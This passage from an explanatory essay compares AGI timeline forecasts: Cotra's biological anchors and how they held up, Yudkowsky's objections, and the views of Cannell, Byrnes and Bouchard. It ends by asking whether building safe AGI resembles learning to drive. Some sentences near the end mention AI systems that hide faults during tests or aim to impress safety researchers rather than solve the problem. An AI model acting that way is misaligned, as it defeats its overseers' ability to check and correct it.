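It would be hard to remove every human influence. Mathematical ideas turn up in physics, engineering and recipes, so removing the textbooks would still leave mathematics in the data. People also choose where to point a camera and what a simulation contains. A fair version of the first experiment would require training a model as large as the best current ones, at great expense, on data that no customer wants it to understand.

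## Forecasts drawn from the comparison

Without such experiments, forecasters have had to guess how much a machine would need of what people bring to a driving lesson. They can't get a date for AGI from either view of the mind without also assuming something about engineers.

People who hold the general-learner view can expect AGI soon only if they think engineers can soon find the brain's learning method and run it on computers they can afford, since even a general method could take a century to discover. The evolved-specialisation view implies a long wait only if engineers must build the inherited mechanisms one by one or repeat the search that produced them. Language models have weakened that premise, since a machine can apparently pick up some products of evolution from human text.

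Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* combines parts of both views. It starts from the fact that a teenager learns to drive with far less practice than Waymo's system, and suggests that evolution optimised people for learning from few examples. If so, the teenager has a general learning method, but one that evolution tuned over a very long time. The article calls current AI designs very crude because they probably don't contain hundreds of millions of carefully optimised decisions. It also assumes that a good learner needs that much tuning.

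### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation training would take if it were more like a human childhood or more like evolution. She asked when a project might be able to afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That standard concerns a model's effect on the world rather than whether its abilities are as broad as a human's, though many readers treated her dates as dates for AGI. She posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* online for comments and warned that many of the numbers were still changing.

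Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) explains how she arrived at them. Each "biological anchor" is a different estimate of how many arithmetic operations it took to train the human brain.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra counted the operations one brain performs between birth and the age of 32. That span is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the brain, the total is 10²⁴. Her own median was much higher, at about 10²⁸, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones. A low figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had a good chance of being transformative.

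The evolution anchor estimates the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, and got a median of about 10⁴¹ operations. That is about 5,000 operations per second for each animal over 600 million years (2 × 10¹⁶ seconds). One critic thought this total might be far too low, because repeating evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment.

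For the genome anchor, Cotra imagined a model that does as much computation per second of experience as a brain but has only as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. Training this model resembles evolution adjusting genes. It takes years to see how well a set of genes has worked, so each piece of training data represents years of life. Training comes to about 10³³ operations in total.

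Cotra put most of her weight, 65%, on estimates for an ordinary neural network that computes about as fast as the brain. These estimates depend on the "horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. A learner driver can tell within a second that a turn of the wheel was too sharp, but may need years to learn that a habit at junctions is dangerous. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 32 years. She reserved another 10% for the possibility that all her estimates were far too low.

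The choice of anchor depends largely on which of the two views of the mind one accepts, though the match is loose because the anchors measure computation and the views are about how minds work. If people learn nearly everything in one lifetime by a method that engineers can match, the lifetime anchor fits. If evolution produced most of human intelligence and engineers have to repeat that process, the evolution anchor fits, and the computation required is ten trillion times as great. The genome anchor suits somebody who agrees with Zador that evolution took a long time to find a compact set of rules. Somebody could also believe in hundreds of evolved modules and still expect training to find equivalents with far less computation than random mutation needed.

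### How fast the computation grew

Cotra's combined forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. The writer Scott Alexander reviewed it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), relying on a report card by John Crox. Cotra had expected effective computation, which counts both the operations available and how efficiently programs use them, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 3.0.

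Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said this was the part she had researched least. Later work found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like the task in that study. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly close.

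A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If effective computation grows by a constant factor *g* each year, it reaches a requirement of *C* operations after

$$t=\frac{\log(C/10^{23})}{\log g}$$

years. This leaves out the changes in growth that Cotra built into her own model:

| Anchor | Operations needed | Cotra's weight | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
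|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, basing the forecast on evolution rather than childhood delays it by about 12 years instead of 23. No one can count on such growth continuing until 2037, since companies would run out of money and electricity, but the table shows why one wrong rate could change the forecast more than a philosophical disagreement about the brain. When Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra had already moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022.

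In raw operations, the largest known training runs of 2025 were below the lifetime anchor. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) repeats estimates of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and more than 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. However, Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the better algorithms of later models. At 10.7-fold growth a year, 10²³ operations become about 1.5 × 10²⁹ after six years. By that measure, the best models of 2026 have passed the lifetime anchor, but the genome anchor is still several thousand times higher and the evolution anchor nearly a trillion times higher.

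AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a childhood's worth of computation does not seem to be enough for a change that large with present methods. But models built with these methods have proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, using a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used. Engineers evidently don't have to repeat evolution's whole search to get some of the abilities it eventually made possible.

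### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they know so little about how either would use computation to produce intelligence.

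In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much engineers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the first of these. In 1988, Hans Moravec used such a graph to predict human-level AI by about 2010. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would match this by then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

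The comparison with energy is slightly overstated. Language models improve fairly predictably as companies use more computation to train them, and nobody has found a similar rule for watts. But that relationship applies to one kind of learner, so we can't use it to tell how much computation a different kind would need.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the anchors as a tool for informing forecasts rather than a complete forecast. Alexander's retrospective also defends much of the method. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026, and progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky argued for earlier dates on the grounds that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first, and Alexander considers this a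 good argument.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* sides more firmly with Yudkowsky. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, and it is hard to see what their thinking contributed to human intelligence. Alexander replied that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The essay compares this to trusting an economist who gives a 10% chance to Christ's return and 10% to the arrival of helpful aliens, as long as the rest of the forecast looks normal. It also says Yudkowsky expected changes like the discovery that models do better when they compute for longer before answering. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain Cotra's error.

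A reader of the retrospective suggested that if Cotra had got the algorithms right, she might have adjusted some other number until the result looked respectable again. Nobody can test this, but any model with many uncertain inputs carries that risk. Yudkowsky's record is also hard to score, because he offered few numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) could cite only a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030. A forecast of "sooner than 2050" is much easier to get right than a full set of probabilities.

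### Cannell, Byrnes and Bouchard

In 2015 Cannell reasoned from his universal learning hypothesis that AGI should arrive at about the time engineers could train networks with about as many neurons and synapses as the brain. One graphics chip could then handle about 10 billion connections. A reader calculated that matching the brain's 150 trillion synapses would take 15,000 such chips, whereas Cannell had suggested about 1,000. A large organisation could have obtained either number, and Cannell concluded that AGI could be surprisingly close and might appear suddenly.

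He was largely right that simple learning methods would keep improving with more computing power and data. But he expected engineers to raise machines in virtual worlds, starting with worlds that had no computers in them, so that a machine would not suspect it was in a simulation. Companies instead trained their models on internet text, which includes a great deal of discussion of computers and AI. Training on this text made the models capable much sooner, but also made his main safety proposal very hard to apply.

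Byrnes, who challenged engineers to build a machine that learns to drive as people do, also bases his argument on the cortex. In 2025 he argued that it contains a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure, its design has to fit in a small genome, and it copes with problems that people never evolved to solve. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but no simulation based on one of them does anything very impressive. Byrnes infers that researchers have yet to discover an important learning method.

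He defines AGI as a system that could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help, and he doesn't think language models will ever do this. But he expects that once someone finds the missing method, one gaming graphics card will be enough to train and run a human-level system. He thinks it would then take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from a system that is clearly relevant to AGI to one that far exceeds people in almost every field. That transition might take two years or less.

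His extra premises are that the method is simple enough to find and needs little enough computing power to run. A commenter objected to the hardware estimate because 100 trillion synapses, at one byte each, would need 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes guesses in a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that the brain stores less than one large graphics processor can, and says that it almost certainly stores less than 1,000 of them can. Nobody understands the brain well enough to check whether he is right.

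Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gives AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance by the end of 2032, and possibly less than 1 in 10,000. Bouchard also uses learning as the standard, arguing that general intelligence has to include learning new things quickly from little data. The main example is AlphaStar, which first imitated people and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft II. A human professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed roughly 2,500 times as much.

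Bouchard argues that more data and computation can't make up for this, because many jobs, such as psychotherapy, leave few records to learn from, and conditions change before a slow learner can adapt. Bouchard also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that another increase in reinforcement learning as large as the one companies had already made would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. The forecast also assumes that nobody will find a much more efficient method, or a way round the problem, before 2033.

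| | Cannell, 2015 | Byrnes, 2025 | Bouchard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was missing | Mostly scale and suitable training | The cortex's core learning method | Fast learning from little data |
| What AGI would take | A network about as large as the brain | A new method and about one gaming graphics card | Basic research that nobody can schedule |
| When | Surprisingly close | Probably 5 to 25 years | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |
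| Cause for concern | Yes, though careful training could help | Severe, and with little warning | Very little in the near term |

Byrnes and Bouchard both think that general intelligence is mainly an ability to learn and that current methods lack something basic, but they disagree about what it would take to find it. Bouchard sees no particular reason to expect the discovery soon, and especially no reason to expect it without warning. Byrnes expects little warning because one good idea might be enough. He had already complained in 2023 that people mistake doubts about language models for reasons not to worry about AI, even though another kind of AI could still be dangerous.

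One commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay gave a further reason to take the next decade seriously. A training run of about 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps what a brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Small groups could then try many ideas at that scale. Another commenter thought it would be a relief if language models failed, because neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't explained the brain.

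Events in 2026 counted against parts of both forecasts. Bouchard had asked why language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific field. About six months later, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős conjecture, and the other mathematical results soon followed. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical successful person, which counts against Bouchard's stronger claim that slow learners can't adapt. None of this shows that a model can learn any job as a person would, but it makes odds of 1 in 1,000 look far too confident.

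Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer people who said that somebody would already have found a much better kind of AI if one existed. He pointed out that nobody had claimed the million-dollar prize long offered for a proof, so a problem could stay unsolved for a long time without being impossible. He added that many proofs look elegant afterwards, even though people struggled to find them.

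Byrnes's general point still holds after the proof in November 2026, since the problem turned out to be solvable. But a proof of 17 million lines is a poor example of a simple idea that everybody had overlooked. More importantly, Claude supplied the crucial steps. Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids like search engines and programming tools, limited by existing human knowledge. The proof went beyond that limit in at least one field, though a human mathematician was still involved. It also makes it more plausible that a language model could help find the learning method Byrnes worries about.

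In June 2026 he stood by his view of language models but regretted saying they would "plateau". He noted that chess programs keep getting better at chess but still can't take over the world. This position is clearer but harder to test, because any new achievement can be counted among the things language models were always going to be good at. His example of the billion-dollar company is still a useful test.

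### Whether building safe AGI is like driving

The competence argument is also a forecast, but about engineers rather than brains. People can drive even though it seems too hard for them, so they might also be able to build safe AGI. By Bartha's test, whether this follows depends on whether what makes driving manageable also applies to building safe AGI.

Drivers can easily see and correct small steering errors. A commenter on Apprentice's post contrasted this with computer programs, where a single wrong bit can be fatal. Trained networks tolerate small changes better than most programs do, since altering one parameter rarely matters. But a small change in training can have wide effects. For example, training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its answers on other subjects.

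Engineers get quick feedback about some faults in AI systems, such as rude answers or code that doesn't run. They get much less about faults that appear only when a system has real power, or faults the system has learned to hide during tests. In this respect, making AGI safe is more like checking for traffic at a hidden junction than like steering, because mistakes often have no immediate consequences. Byrnes sees a related problem with asking AI systems to help with safety research. People have often found mistaken ideas about safety convincing, so a system whose goal was to impress them could succeed without solving the problem.

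The choice of example is also a problem, because driving comes to mind only after humans have turned out to be able to do it. If 100 tasks had once looked impossible and people had managed only five, driving would still be among the five. To know how much to trust an impression of impossibility, one would also need to consider the tasks people failed at, such as writing large programs without bugs, which looked difficult from the start and still is.

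Driving became manageable over a century. Each crash harmed a limited number of people, and engineers and lawmakers could learn from it. AI developers can also learn from many trials with weaker systems, but those lessons may not apply to the first system that could do irreversible harm. That depends partly on how suddenly it arrives. There could be many useful trials if abilities keep growing from one model to the next, but there may be few if Byrnes is right about a change within two years.

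Optimists can best reply by using the whole road system as the example, including the people who designed it. Nobody was born able to drive safely at 100 km/h, but engineers and lawmakers gradually brought the task within human ability. AI developers could do something similar by giving early systems little power, testing each system before giving it more, and designing controls that make mistakes easy to reverse. Waymo is a small precedent. Its driverless cars looked out of reach for years, but the company introduced them city by city and built up a good safety record.

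This reply gives a real reason for hope, but it assumes that developers will go slowly enough and that dangerous faults will appear while they can still be corrected. Waymo could also measure safety by counting crashes per mile, whereas nobody has an equally good measure for an AGI. A proof checker can't supply one until somebody defines "safe" precisely.

### What researchers expected and what happened

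In a 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals collectively gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. The 2023 respondents also gave an even chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation, but by 2116. The two achievements sound nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

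Researchers were also sceptical about existing methods. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) reports that about three quarters of AI experts doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. In a survey published the same year by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety disagree and think language models are on a smooth path to superhuman AI. He shares the doubts about scaling but still thinks AGI could come within a few years, so those doubts do not imply a late date.

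In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI could write prize-worthy novels and finish years of research very quickly. The experts' average was 23% and the public's was 26%. A critic noted that these were not strictly probabilities, because the question asked what share of a panel would later choose that scenario as the best description. All these surveys came before the mathematical results of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

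Older forecasts of AGI have often been too early. Moravec's date of 2010 was one example. Another came from Yudkowsky, who wrote as a teenager in 1999 that 2020 was the most realistic estimate for an AI that improved itself beyond human level. The writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he could still be right. Charles Platt observed that forecasters always seem to put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's median of 2050 fitted this pattern exactly. But a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that other Open Philanthropy reports had much longer or shorter timelines, so the match may have been a coincidence.

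More recent forecasts have often predicted advances too late, including Cotra's for algorithms and Bouchard's for scientific ideas. But some revisions have moved dates later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast progress, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier models had.

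Forecasters have predicted computing power more accurately than what machines would do with it, and about the latter they have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Musk expected robotaxis far too early, while Bouchard saw no sign in late 2025 that language models could have a single original idea. How hard people find a task has been a poor guide to when machines will master it. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, whereas no human ever proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided.
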